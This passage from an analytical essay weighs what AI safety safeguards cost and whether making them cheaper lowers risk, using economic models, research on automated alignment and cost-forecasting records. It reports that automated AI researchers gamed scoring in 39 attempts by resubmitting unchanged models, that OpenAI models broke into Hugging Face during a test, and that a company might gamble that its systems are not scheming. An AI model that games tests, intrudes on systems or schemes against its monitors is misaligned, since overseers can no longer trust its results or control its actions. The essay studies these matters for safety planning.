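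Leike warns that the tax can grow from one generation of models to the next. Each generation's aligned model does the research needed to align its successor, so if the successor is aligned but even less efficient, the next round of research costs more. Suppose the research would always take 1% of development cost without the tax, and the safe system's cost multiplier starts at 11. If the multiplier doubles each generation, the share rises from 11% to 22%, then 44%, then 88%. If the multiplier stays the same, the share stays at 11%. An expensive method is therefore much more useful if it can produce successors that are no more expensive to use safely.

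Delay also remains a problem. Leike points out that if alignment research can't keep up with progress in AI, people would have to slow or pause that progress, which would be very hard to coordinate. A safe system that runs ten copies at once may finish as quickly as an unsafe one, but if it has to think ten times as long before each step, a month of research would take ten months.

Even without a market, compute is limited because other teams in the company want it. Shah guessed that ten safety researchers at an unsympathetic company might get about 0.3% of its compute. If their allocation is fixed, a safeguard that makes their work take ten times as much compute means they do a tenth of the research. Leike's argument works better for a company that has decided how much alignment research it needs and will provide the compute to do it.

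### What automated research costs

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested how well current AI systems do one kind of alignment research in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Their agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods that would correct ten faults in small open-weight models, including lying under pressure, agreeing with a user's mistakes and giving in to jailbreaks.

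For each fault, four other agents first surveyed the published research. Five automated researchers then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, wrote a short paper about it and submitted the code to a monitoring model. If the monitor approved, the researcher trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored the result on three to five tests. The researchers shared their results and built on each other's code. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or see the test questions.

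A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the original model and a perfect result. Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. They also helped on a test that the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal. The people submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could try again, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference to their performance.

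The agents cost about $4 an hour each in model usage, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours therefore cost about $130, compared with up to $1,200 for one person working eight hours. If a safer system cost ten times as much to run, as in Leike's tenfold tax, the same search would cost about $1,300, which is still close to the cost of one person's working day.

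The real difference is smaller, because the $4 leaves out the cost of the graphics processors and of the people who built the system and checked the tests. Training alone took about 75 hours of processor time for 150 attempts. The agents were also ordinary Claude models, so the experiment doesn't measure how much less efficient a safer automated researcher would be.

Inexpensive research can also produce a safeguard that makes a model less capable. Anthropic writes that the agents improved the models "without degrading capabilities". But scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, five of them by between 9.5 and 12 points. The check for lost abilities let these methods through because it rejects a method only when the fall is too large to blame on chance, roughly 11 to 13 points on these tests. Any one of the falls could be noise, but if the true effect were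 zero and the results were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in 1,000 times. The results aren't fully independent, since some of the ten methods used the same model, but the pattern suggests that the methods made the models somewhat worse at following instructions.

A further test was closer to commercial use. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours searching for data to train an early version of Opus 4.8. The best data set it found closed 65% of the gap on the same ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model. That data set had about 2,400 examples, which Anthropic calls roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. But the normal procedure has to deal with far more than ten faults, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

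All of this depends on a quick test for the fault. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only when a model works on its own for days. If each attempt took two days to test instead of about an hour, 150 attempts would take five agents 60 days. Chen and colleagues expect safety to improve more slowly than capability in such cases, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

Other safety questions have no agreed test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research is hard to supervise, so people and AI systems can miss the same errors and become confident in a false result. This could happen even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. More spending helps only if it pays for a different kind of check, because ten copies of the same model can all approve the same mistake.

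The monitors did find cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. Most of it was fairly harmless, with agents resubmitting an unchanged model in case it scored higher by chance. However, the agents weren't trying hard to hide the cheating, and their reasoning often described it. A developer that relied on automated researchers to align a more dangerous model would have good reason to pay for stronger supervision. This is one of the few cases where a tenfold cost might be worth accepting.

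So the experiment makes only some long shots look less wasteful. There is little harm in trying to make a hopelessly expensive safeguard cheaper if an attempt costs a few hundred dollars and success is easy to measure. The original objection still largely applies to attempts that take a scarce human expert years, with no way to tell whether they worked.

### Preparing for a larger budget

Some safeguards would remain prohibitive under today's budgets even after successful research. That research could still be useful if governments and companies later became willing to give up much more for safety.

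In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. The group calls the plan a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In an interview for Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo argued that a delay would give society more time to solve the problems superintelligence creates.

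Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, had already sorted futures by political will and by the time available for safety work in each. The differences are enormous. One safeguard discussed in the AI 2040 project's alignment roadmap is whole brain emulation, which means running a working copy of a human brain on a computer. People could then work at the speed of AI systems and would not have to trust those systems on questions that are hard to check. The roadmap contains a very uncertain estimate of three to five years for this, with help from powerful AI. Dividing that by the time available gives the cost ratio for delay:

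| Plan | Source of the extra time | Time for safety work | Cost ratio of a 3–5 year safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years | 0.3–0.5 |
| B | Action by the US government | 1–3 years | 1–5 |
| C | A leading company's own head start | 2–9 months | 4–30 |

The same project fits within the available time in one future and needs up to 30 times the time available in another. It might also cost trillions of dollars. The roadmap rates it as very hard under Plan B and almost hopeless under Plan C.

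Most of the roadmap is about Plan C, in which a responsible company is between one and twelve months ahead. Such a short lead forces many compromises on even a careful developer. The company has to divide its effort between controlling its current AI systems and making sure it can eventually trust them to build their successors. The authors consider dropping the first task early to save resources for the second, which would be a gamble that the current systems aren't scheming. They also worry that the company could run out of time for the repeated testing the plan relies on. A longer lead would make it easier to do both tasks, and to stop at a safer level of capability while doing them.

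Preparing early may save little time, because future researchers may get far more help from AI. One estimate in the roadmap is that if AI speeds up AI research in general by some factor, it speeds up safety research by that factor raised to the power of 0.6. A tenfold general speed-up would therefore make safety research about four times as fast (10^0.6 ≈ 4), and a year of preparation today would save only about three months then. Three months could be the whole lead under Plan C, though it hardly matters under Plan A. Early work is also worth more when AI can't speed it up much, for instance because it requires construction, long trials or negotiations between governments.

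Whether to prepare depends on how likely the budget is to rise in time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance of a rise large enough to pay for a certain safeguard, which would then lower the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points. If preparation raises the chance of having it ready from 40% to 90%, the expected benefit is

0.05 × 0.5 × 20 = 0.5 points.

Research on a more modest safeguard, which lowers the risk by five percentage points, would also be worth 0.5 points if it raised the chance of adoption by ten percentage points. The two projects are equally good if they take the same effort. If preparing the expensive safeguard takes twice as many people, research on the modest one is better unless the chance of a rise is 10% or more.

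Nobody has good evidence for that chance. Budgets rose after the accidents of July 2026, but the pauses lasted weeks, which is weak evidence about whether restraint could last ten years. Planned Obsolescence describes Plan A as, at its most basic, an arms control deal with China. The AI Futures Project considers it plausible enough to aim for, but that is a low standard for someone deciding how to spend a career. The roadmap warns that companies will probably do something less reasonable than even Plan C, which is much less demanding than Plan A.

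The chance of a smaller rise is probably much higher. This favours preparing safeguards that would fit into a few extra months over those that need a decade. It also favours doing the inexpensive preparation first. Researchers can build a prototype, measure what it costs and work out which steps take longest, then leave the full version until somebody is willing to pay for it. If no plausible budget would cover the full version, they will have lost months instead of years.

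Preparation may also make the rise more likely. A government can require a safeguard more easily if a working example exists. The roadmap includes research on how countries can verify that others are keeping an agreement, and demonstrations of danger that might persuade governments to accept higher costs. A rule could make everyone use an expensive alignment method that a competitor would never adopt voluntarily, but only if somebody has already developed the method.

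A sudden rise in the budget could also be short. A company that pauses for six weeks after an accident can switch on a safeguard it has already tested, whereas one that starts from nothing may spend that time writing specifications. According to the roadmap, building the test environments and evaluations could be most of the difficulty in some of its main lines of research. These tools take time to get right, but they cost far less than the safeguards and would be useful even if the budget never rises.

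## Can cheaper safety leave the risk unchanged?

Making a safeguard affordable lowers the risk only if the developer doesn't respond to the extra protection by doing something more dangerous. This response is called risk compensation, and the usual example is driving. *Notes on risk compensation* (Philip Trammell, 2024) describes a 1975 study by Peltzman, which concluded that drivers had largely cancelled out the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously. If AI developers behave the same way, researchers could make a safeguard affordable for every company without reducing the chance of a catastrophe.

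### Trading safety for capability

Trammell models a single developer that receives safety technology from people outside the company, then decides how capable a system to build or how widely to release it. A more capable system is worth more if it works but is also more likely to cause a catastrophe.

An invented formula, simpler than his, illustrates the effect. Let *C* be capability, *S* the level of safety technology and *C*/*S* the chance of a catastrophe, which leaves the developer with nothing. The developer chooses *C* to maximise

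*C*(1 − *C*/*S*).

The developer's best choice is *C* = *S*/2, so the risk is 50% whatever *S* is. If researchers double *S* from 2 to 4, the developer doubles its capability from 1 to 2. Its expected payoff also doubles, but the risk stays at 50%.

The 50% figure depends on the formula. Trammell sets the chance of survival at *e*^(−*C*/*S*), which gives a risk of about 63% at every level of *S*. With either formula, doubling *S* lets the developer double its capability at the same risk. Trammell therefore compares safety research to a fall in the price of capability. The developer may respond by choosing more capability, just as a shopper may buy more carrots when they become cheaper.

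The offset isn't always exact. It depends on how the developer feels about having no risky AI at all. Let *k* be the value it places on that outcome, with a catastrophe counting as zero. The developer now maximises (*C* + *k*)(1 − *C*/*S*), and the risk it chooses is

½(1 − *k*/*S*).

| Safety technology (*S*) | Risk if *k* = 1 | Risk if *k* = 0 | Risk if *k* = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
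| 4 | 37.5% | 50% | 62.5% |
| 8 | 43.8% | 50% | 56.3% |

When *k* is 0, the developer considers life without AI as bad as a catastrophe, and safety research leaves the risk unchanged. When *k* is negative, it considers life without AI even worse, and the research lowers the risk. When *k* is positive, which Trammell thinks is more typical, the research raises the risk. For example, a developer with a *k* of 1 would take no risk at *S* = 1, but better safety technology would lead it to take some. He points out that if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now.

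These results count only the chance of survival. Someone who also values what the extra capability can do would regard the trade more favourably.

### What keeps capability from rising

Suppose the developer can't go beyond a capability of 1. With *k* at 0 and *S* at 2, it chooses 1 and the risk is 50%. At *S* = 4 it would like to choose 2 but has to stay at 1, so the risk falls to 25%. At *S* = 8 the risk is 12.5%. With *k* at 1, the risk rises to 33% at *S* = 3 and then falls in the same way.

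Aviation seems to have followed that second path. Early improvements made flying common enough for accidents to become a problem, and later ones greatly reduced the chance that a flight would crash. Airlines had little to gain by offsetting the later improvements with reckless flying, which would have saved passengers only a few minutes and a little money.

An AI developer's limit could be the computing power it can get or the point where further progress becomes too expensive. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* calls this limit the performance boundary. The app implements a model by Robert Trager and colleagues, in which companies that don't care about safety may already operate at the boundary. Those companies can't speed up, so any safety improvement they adopt reduces the risk. Companies that hold back for safety reasons have room to speed up,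 and only the largest improvements are sure to help. In the example with *k* at 0, improvements don't reduce the risk until *S* passes 2.

Technical limits tend to move. For example, installed compute doubles every six months in Gan's model. If the limit in the example rises from 1 to 2 while *S* stays at 4, the developer moves up to 2 and the risk returns to 50%. Modeling Cooperation adds that a safety improvement might itself encourage researchers to raise the limit.

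A law could set a firmer limit, for example by capping the pace of research for every developer. Requiring more safety work without such a cap does less. In Gan's model, requiring every developer to put 25% of its compute into safety, up from 5%, lowers the chance of a catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%, because the developers are still racing.

How much developers compensate for cheaper safety therefore depends on how much they are holding back. One commenter on Trammell's post saw no meaningful restraint in AI, and so little for safety research to undo. Trammell largely agreed about the present, but expected restraint to grow once systems offered enormous benefits at a large risk. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI had slowed Astra and Anthropic had withheld Mythos from the public, so these two companies now have more room to compensate than they did when he wrote.

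### If the alternative was to wait

The earlier threshold model covers whether a developer adopts a safeguard, but not what the developer does if it doesn't adopt one. The developer might release the system unprotected or not release it at all.

Let *R* be the chance that the unprotected system causes a catastrophe, *f* the fraction of that risk the safeguard removes, and *q* the chance that the developer would have withheld the system without the safeguard. Before the research, the risk is (1 − *q*)*R*. If the research leads the developer to adopt the safeguard and release the system, the risk becomes (1 − *f*)*R*. The change is

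*R*(*q* − *f*).

The research lowers the risk only if *f*, the share of the risk that the safeguard removes, is greater than *q*, the chance that the developer would have waited without the research. Suppose a system carries a 10% risk and the safeguard removes 80% of it. If *q* is 30%, the research cuts the risk from 7% to 2%. If *q* is 90%, the research raises the risk from 1% to 2%.

Harm can still occur when a system is withheld, though the formula assumes it can't. A rival may release a similar system, and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test rather than while serving customers. For both reasons, the research looks more valuable than the formula suggests.

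Wei Dai describes a case in which *q* is high and *f* is low. In *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* (2025), he calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough to hold back a system until somebody solves it. Other problems are too obscure for them to notice. Solving a legible problem removes a reason to wait, so the system arrives sooner and researchers have less time for the obscure ones. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems may do little good or even cause harm, and that making obscure problems legible matters more than solving either kind.

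Several commenters doubted that leaders would wait. One noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after its Grok model called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to make companies release a system even if someone clearly demonstrated a 20% chance of catastrophic problems. A third thought leaders already understood the danger but found waiting too expensive, and would take alignment seriously once it was cheap. If these commenters are right, *q* is low and cheaper safeguards are valuable. Dai also acknowledges an argument he attributes to Christiano, that researchers may need to solve legible problems, such as aligning current models, before less legible ones.

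A safeguard might also make things worse by postponing an accident. *AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024) compares this to giving chalk to a climber who is bound to fall, which lets her climb higher and so fall further. A safeguard that prevents small failures might mean that the first serious one happens in a more powerful system. This conclusion depends on assuming that a failure is coming anyway. If an early failure is certain without the safeguard and would do 10 units of damage, while a late one would do 100, the safeguard lowers the expected damage as long as it reduces the chance of the late failure to below 10%. But the July break-in prompted OpenAI to tighten its security, and a company that never has a minor accident may not get such a warning.

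### When compute gets cheaper

Some savings make capability cheaper along with safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study the clearest example, a fall in the price of compute. Rival developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety:

performance = *B* × (compute for performance)^β

safety = *A* × (compute for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

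*A* and *B* measure how productive a developer is, while α and β measure how quickly results improve with extra compute. θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Safety is expressed as odds, so a value of 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding a disaster. Each developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance, and a disaster leaves everyone worse off. The equations have no convenient exact solution, so Jensen and colleagues solved them by computer and tested their claims on many sets of parameter values rather than proving them.

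If a developer quadruples both kinds of compute, its safety is multiplied by

4^(α − θβ).

With α and β both at 0.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster double when θ is 0, stay the same when θ is 1 and halve when θ is 2. For identical rivals, Jensen and colleagues found that cheaper compute lowers safety when θ is greater than α/β and raises it when θ is smaller. Nobody knows what θ is for advanced AI. Anthropic expects monitoring to become harder as its models improve. This suggests that θ is above zero, but it doesn't show whether θ is high enough for cheaper compute to lower safety.

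If only one developer gets cheaper compute, a large enough subsidy makes it so dominant that its rivals can't compete, and it can afford to spend heavily on safety. A modest subsidy can increase the risk, particularly if it goes to a developer that is behind. When safety gets much harder as performance improves, helping the laggard catch up makes both developers cut corners on safety to win. Subsidising the leader is then better, and if this trade-off is steep enough, subsidising nobody is better still. When the trade-off is weak and any developer can cause a disaster, subsidising the laggard is safer, because a wider gap would push it to cut corners.

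Even a subsidy to the more careful developer can backfire, because a careless rival may respond by taking more risk. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of this work, suggests offering discounts only to developers who pass a safety audit. That would give developers a reason to spend some of the saving on safety.

The number of competitors may also matter. In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on the risk from AGI reverses at a critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources may improve safety, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Above the critical number, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a rival could cause the same catastrophe.

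The same distinction applies to research on safeguards. Faster chips and more efficient software make it cheaper to run both a monitor and the model being monitored. The linear probe in Anthropic's classifiers mainly makes screening cheaper, so it does less to advance capabilities.

### How much compensation happens?

The evidence from other fields is mixed. Trammell writes that many studies after Peltzman's found little or no compensation, and that safety measures usually have some effect in the intended direction. He considers the evidence for large compensation especially strong in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, where driving slightly faster can greatly improve a driver's chance of winning. But he gives no effect sizes, so we can't use his summary to estimate how much of a safeguard's benefit is lost to compensation. He also warns that compensation can be slow to appear, because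 drivers need time to notice that their cars are safer.

AI development is more like car racing than ordinary driving, at least in how much it rewards being slightly ahead, but developers may or may not behave like racing drivers. Trammell conjectures that training on human ratings, the method behind InstructGPT, may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable models by making them more reliable. OpenAI restarting its largest training run in August 2026 after tightening security would fit the same pattern, but the company might have restarted it even without the tighter security.

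In the racing experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% didn't make players more careful. This is weak evidence that safeguards would lower the overall risk. If developers are equally insensitive to danger, they won't take more risk just because a safeguard reduces the danger.

Developers choose capability based on how much they believe safety has improved. In the example without a cap and with *k* at 0, suppose researchers raise *S* from 2 to 3 but the developer thinks they have raised it to 4. The developer chooses a capability of 2, and the real risk rises from 50% to 67%. If the developer thinks *S* is only 2.5, it chooses a capability of 1.25 and the risk falls to 42%. A safeguard that looks better than it is can therefore be worse than none, which is a concern with methods like the refusal training that passed three safety tests and failed a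 fourth. By contrast, evaluations that reveal a hidden danger give the developer a reason to slow down.

### Which savings are most exposed?

Savings on safeguards that a developer already uses are among the least likely to be offset by added risk. If Anthropic had spent all the compute saved by its later classifiers on capability, it would have added less than a fifth of the compute it was using to serve customers. Weakening the protection instead would break its promise to keep the classifiers robust.

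When research makes a withheld system safe enough to release, its benefit is much more likely to be offset, because the developer may stop withholding the system. Other things being equal, Trammell therefore prefers work that protects the moderately capable systems developers were going to release anyway. He also favours areas where developers will take a long time to respond, because the risk is lower in the meantime.

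Research that makes it less dangerous to run ahead of safety knowledge has a similar weakness. In the earlier example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms do better keeping to the pace of safety knowledge if racing carries a risk of more than 5% a year. Suppose the risk is 6% and better containment halves it to 3%. Both firms now do better racing. If they had been keeping to the safe pace, the containment research has raised their risk from zero to 3%, whereas if they were already racing, it has halved the risk. Speeding up safety knowledge doesn't have this drawback. If it advances at three-quarters of racing speed instead of half, profits at the safe pace grow by 7.5% a year, against 10% for racing, and both firms do better at the safe pace whenever racing carries a risk of more than 2.5% a year.

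Compensation also changes which costs researchers should aim to reduce. A careful company will pay more for a safeguard but has more room to speed up afterwards, while a careless one is already going nearly as fast as it can. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard would lower the risk by ten percentage points at either company if capability stayed the same, but that the careful company would offset 70% of this by speeding up and the careless one none. Raising the careless company's chance of adoption by ten points would then reduce the risk as much as raising the careful company's by 33. Because the careless company will also pay less for safety, this favours work on safeguards that are already fairly cheap but still cost slightly more than it will pay.

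## Does the conclusion survive uncertainty about costs?

To choose a safeguard that costs slightly more than a company will pay, a researcher has to know roughly what it will cost and how much the company will pay. Usually nobody knows either when the research begins. For example, someone who assumed that Anthropic's later classifiers would cost as much to run as its first ones would have guessed nearly 30 times too high, even though the first ones already worked and Anthropic had published their cost.

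Predicting the cost of a safeguard that nobody has built is harder still. The safety cost is the difference between a system with the safeguard and one without it, so the forecaster has to predict the unprotected system too, including how much compute it will use and how soon rivals will have something similar. The forecaster must also guess which method will work. If models keep writing out their reasoning in a readable form, a developer may be able to use a cheaper second model to watch for dangerous plans. If they don't, the developer will need another method, and nobody can say what a method that doesn't exist yet will cost. The cost also depends on how capable the system is when the developer needs the safeguard.

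### How the cost could change as AI advances

Cotton-Barratt's safety tax functions show how the cost of safety changes as a technology becomes more capable. He measures safety and capability by the resources invested in each, such as dollars or researcher-months. The safety tax is the safety investment divided by the capability investment, so a tax of 10% means one dollar spent on safety for every ten spent on capability.

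Cotton-Barratt thinks most dangers call for both a lasting solution and some permanent spending. Even a solved problem usually leaves a small running cost. Attacks on computers keep changing, but individual security flaws can often be fixed completely.

He expects the tax to start low, because weak technology can do little damage. It should end at a constant level, once nothing important is left to learn about making the technology more capable or safer. In between, he expects a peak, because developers have to work out how to make the technology safe as well as put the safety measures in place. There could also be several peaks, or none above the long-run level if people finish the safety research early.

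Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technology needs the following investments:

| Capability investment so far | Safety investment needed | Safety tax | New safety investment per unit of new capability investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5% | |
| 200 | 60 | 30% | 55% |
| 400 | 80 | 20% | 10% |

A developer that will accept a tax of up to 20% would accept the tax at the first and last stages but not at the middle one. The tax compares total safety work with total capability work, so it understates how sharply the required safety work rises in the middle stage. To get from 100 to 200 safely, the developer has to add more than half as much safety work as capability work.

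Cotton-Barratt guesses that the height of the safety tax's peak matters most for whether people can coordinate to pay it, followed by how suddenly the peak comes, how long it lasts and the tax's long-run level. He thinks the world would cope fairly easily if the tax never rose above 0.1%, but would need very serious coordination if safety ever took 1,000 times as much investment as capability. He thinks the peak for AI will probably come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. If so, measurements on current models come from a part of the curve where the tax is lower. He also expects AI's curve to be unusually changeable, because a particular advance could alter how much safety a developer gets for its money.

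The curve is drawn as if there were a clear line between safe and unsafe, but more investment can usually lower the risk further. Cotton-Barratt suggests drawing contours instead, like those on a map, each showing the tax needed to keep the risk at a given level. In the example, suppose that at 200 units of capability, reducing the risk to 10% takes 20 units of safety and reducing it to 1% takes 60. A developer with a budget of 40 can reach the first target but not the second. Two people could agree on all these figures and still disagree about whether the developer can make the system safe enough, because only one of them would accept a 10% risk.

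When people understand a danger well, the contours tend to lie close together. For AI they may be far apart, because nobody knows how hard the problem is. The contours could move closer together as researchers learn more, but only if it is clear whether their work has succeeded.

### How accurate are cost forecasts in other fields?

Environmental and workplace regulators face a similar problem, because they have to estimate what a protection will cost before requiring companies to adopt it. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compared such forecasts with later estimates for 25 rules, mostly American. It counted a forecast as accurate if the later figure was within 25% of it or within the forecast's own margin of error. Regulators overestimated the total cost of 12 rules, underestimated two and were accurate for five. There was too little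 evidence to judge the other six.

Companies often found cheaper methods than regulators had expected, which suggests that a safeguard's cost may fall once companies have to use it. But companies also often prevented less pollution than planned, which lowered the total cost of some rules. The two main US agencies in the sample, which regulate the environment and workplace safety, overestimated the cost per unit for six rules and underestimated it for six. An AI company could similarly report that monitoring had cost half as much as expected when it had monitored only half of its systems.

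Who makes the forecast also matters. Simpson (2011), in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, describes a study that used industry's cost forecasts for 12 rules instead of the government's. All 12 forecasts were too high, and 11 were more than double the later figure. AI developers are often the only people who can estimate what a safeguard would cost them, and they have a similar reason to exaggerate when a government is considering requiring it.

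Simpson doubts that regulators' forecasts are biased. If a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150, the best forecast is 100. That forecast will be either twice the actual cost or two-thirds of it, so the average ratio of forecast to actual cost is 1.33, even though the forecast is unbiased. In 18 cases with usable figures, he found no statistically significant bias. He is more concerned about the size of the errors. US regulators expected a rule on lead in workplaces to cost $224 million, but it cost about $20 million. A British food safety rule cost about five times its forecast of $5 million.

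Half of the 18 costs came within 25% of the forecast, but large misses make the spread wide. The standard deviation of the ratios is about 0.38 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of 2.4 in either direction. The sample is small and far from random, since Simpson could use only rules with records of both the forecast and the actual cost.

Forecasters often misjudge how companies will comply with a rule as well as how much compliance will cost. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, examined 28 studies of 13 US environmental rules. For nearly 70% of the rules, companies complied in substantially different ways than the government had expected. Forecasters also misjudged what would have happened without the rule, for instance by getting energy prices wrong.

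Planners of large public projects tend to make the opposite mistake and underestimate costs. Harrington and colleagues point to the French attempt to build a canal across Panama in the 1880s, whose engineers relied on their experience at Suez and badly underestimated the task. They also explain that choosing the option with the lowest estimate makes underestimation more likely. Suppose two designs would each cost 10, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 5 or 15. A planner who picks the design with the lower estimate will see a 5 three times out of four, so the chosen design's estimate will average 7.5 even though it will cost 10. For the same reason, a researcher who picks the safeguard with the lowest estimated cost should expect it to cost more than estimated.

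These comparisons suggest that cost forecasts are commonly off by a factor of two or three, even when the industry already exists and the forecast covers only a few years. Forecasts for a first attempt to protect a new kind of AI system will probably be further off. The comparisons don't show whether people overestimate or underestimate AI safety costs.

### Testing the conclusion with numbers

Part of the argument holds even when costs are uncertain. Lowering a safeguard's cost changes a yes-or-no decision about using it only if the reduction brings the cost within the budget. But to choose a project on this basis, a researcher has to predict where that will happen.

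To see how much the prediction matters, suppose that the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of cost to budget follows a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. If *m* is 0, the best guess is that the cost equals the budget. An *m* of −1 means a tenth of the budget, and an *m* of 1 means ten times the budget. The standard deviation *s* measures how uncertain the guess is, and there is about a two-thirds chance that the true ratio is within a factor of 10^*s* of the guess.

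If research halves the cost, it makes the safeguard affordable when the logarithm starts between 0 and 0.301, the logarithm of 2. The chance of this is

Φ((0.301 − *m*)/*s*) − Φ(−*m*/*s*),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. For example, when *m* is 0 and *s* is 1, the chance is 0.618 − 0.5, or about 12%.

| Spread (*s*) | Typical error | Best guess is a tenth of the budget (*m* = −1) | Best guess equals the budget (*m* = 0) | Best guess is ten times the budget (*m* = 1) |
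|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Factor of 2 | 0.04% | 34% | 1% |
| 1 | Factor of 10 | 6% | 12% | 8% |
| 2 | Factor of 100 | 5% | 6% | 5% |

If costs are known fairly precisely, research in the intermediate scenario is about 36 times as likely to make the difference as in the expensive one. If cost estimates are off by a factor of ten, it is only 1.4 times as likely. If they are off by a factor of 100, it is less than 1.2 times as likely as in either alternative, a difference too small to guide anyone's choice of project.

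The intermediate scenario's advantage disappears because halving the cost always covers the same narrow strip of the scale. A narrow bell curve centred next to the strip has a third of its area there, while one centred a factor of ten away has almost none. A very wide curve has only a small share of its area in the strip, wherever it is centred. So uncertainty makes the extreme scenarios more promising, but it also cuts the chance in the intermediate scenario from 34% to 6%.

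The errors in Simpson's sample would put AI safety near the top of the table. With a spread of 0.38, the three chances are about 0.4%, 28% and 3%, close to the gains of 0.7, 30 and 2.9 percentage points from the earlier model with a soft limit. The shape of that limit was arbitrary, but it represents about as much uncertainty as regulators have had about costs.

The budget is uncertain too. Under the plans that Greenblatt sorted by political will, the time available for safety work ranges from two months to about ten years, a factor of 60. If every proportional step in that range is equally likely, the budget's logarithm has a spread of about 0.5. Combining this with a spread of 0.38 for the cost gives

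√(0.38² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.63,

if the two are independent. The chances are then 4%, 18% and 8%. Intermediate costs are still the best target, but now by a factor of only about two over expensive ones. This uses the forecasting record for regulations, so it is probably too favourable to the argument.

A researcher might not be able to make a best guess at all. Suppose the cost could lie anywhere within four factors of ten, from 1% of some amount to 100 times that amount, with every doubling equally likely. Statisticians call this a log-uniform distribution. Halving the cost then makes the safeguard affordable with a probability of

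log₁₀(2) / 4 ≈ 7.5%,

wherever the budget lies within the range, as long as twice the budget is also within it. There is no peak left. A budget near the bottom of the range makes research exactly as likely to change the decision as one near the top.

Real costs have a ceiling, though, because a developer can always leave a system switched off. If there is a 30% chance that only leaving it off works, the remaining 70% is spread over the rest of the range, so the 7.5% falls to about 5.3%. This lowers the value of cost-reducing research but doesn't favour any particular budget.

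### Problems of unknown difficulty

We have assumed so far that research always halves the cost. In practice, researchers also don't know how much work it will take to find a better method, or whether one exists. Cotton-Barratt examined this uncertainty in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). He imagines a problem that people solve completely once they have invested some amount *D*, and not at all before then. He counts the difficulty as deeply uncertain if nobody can name a range from *X* to 10*X* that has more than a 30% chance of containing *D*.

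This standard requires a spread of at least 1.3 for the cost ratio. With that spread, the three chances in the table would be 6%, 9% and 7%, so anyone this unsure of the ratio has little reason to prefer the intermediate scenario.

For research effort, Cotton-Barratt proposes treating every doubling within the plausible range as equally likely to bring success. If success could first come at *x* units of work and must come by *y*, the chance of having succeeded by *z* is

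log(*z*/*x*) / log(*y*/*x*).

This is an approximation, and he gives cases where it fails. A project may include a large, predictable task that nobody can skip, so there is no chance of finishing with little effort. There may also be a slow method that is sure to work, which puts an upper limit on the difficulty. And some problems have no solution, so we have to multiply the whole estimate by the chance that one exists.

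*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* uses the same formula to show how misleading a single best guess can be. Suppose others will put 1,000 researcher-years into a problem, and a new group would add 100. If the best guess is that the solution takes 1,050, the group seems certain to make the difference. But if it could take anywhere from 10 to 100,000, with every doubling equally likely, the group's chance is

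log(1,100/1,000) / log(100,000/10) ≈ 1%.

If the best guess were 5,000, the group would seem useless, but it would still have a 1% chance of making the difference. The post recommends "moderate fatalism", which means accepting that one probably won't make the difference while recognising that a small chance may justify the effort.

With this much uncertainty, an estimate of difficulty says less about where to work than one might expect. Cotton-Barratt later estimated the value of a little more research as

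*kB*/*z*,

where *B* is the benefit of a solution, *z* is the work people have already done and *k* measures how tractable the problem is. In his simple model, *k* is the chance of success by some much larger total, divided by the natural logarithm of how many times larger that total is. With a 50% chance of success by 100 times the work done so far, *k* is 0.5/4.6, or 0.11. If reaching the same 50% would take 10,000 times as much work, *k* is 0.5/9.2, or 0.054. Making the problem a hundred times harder only halves the value of working on it, whereas making the benefit a hundred times smaller cuts the value by 99%.

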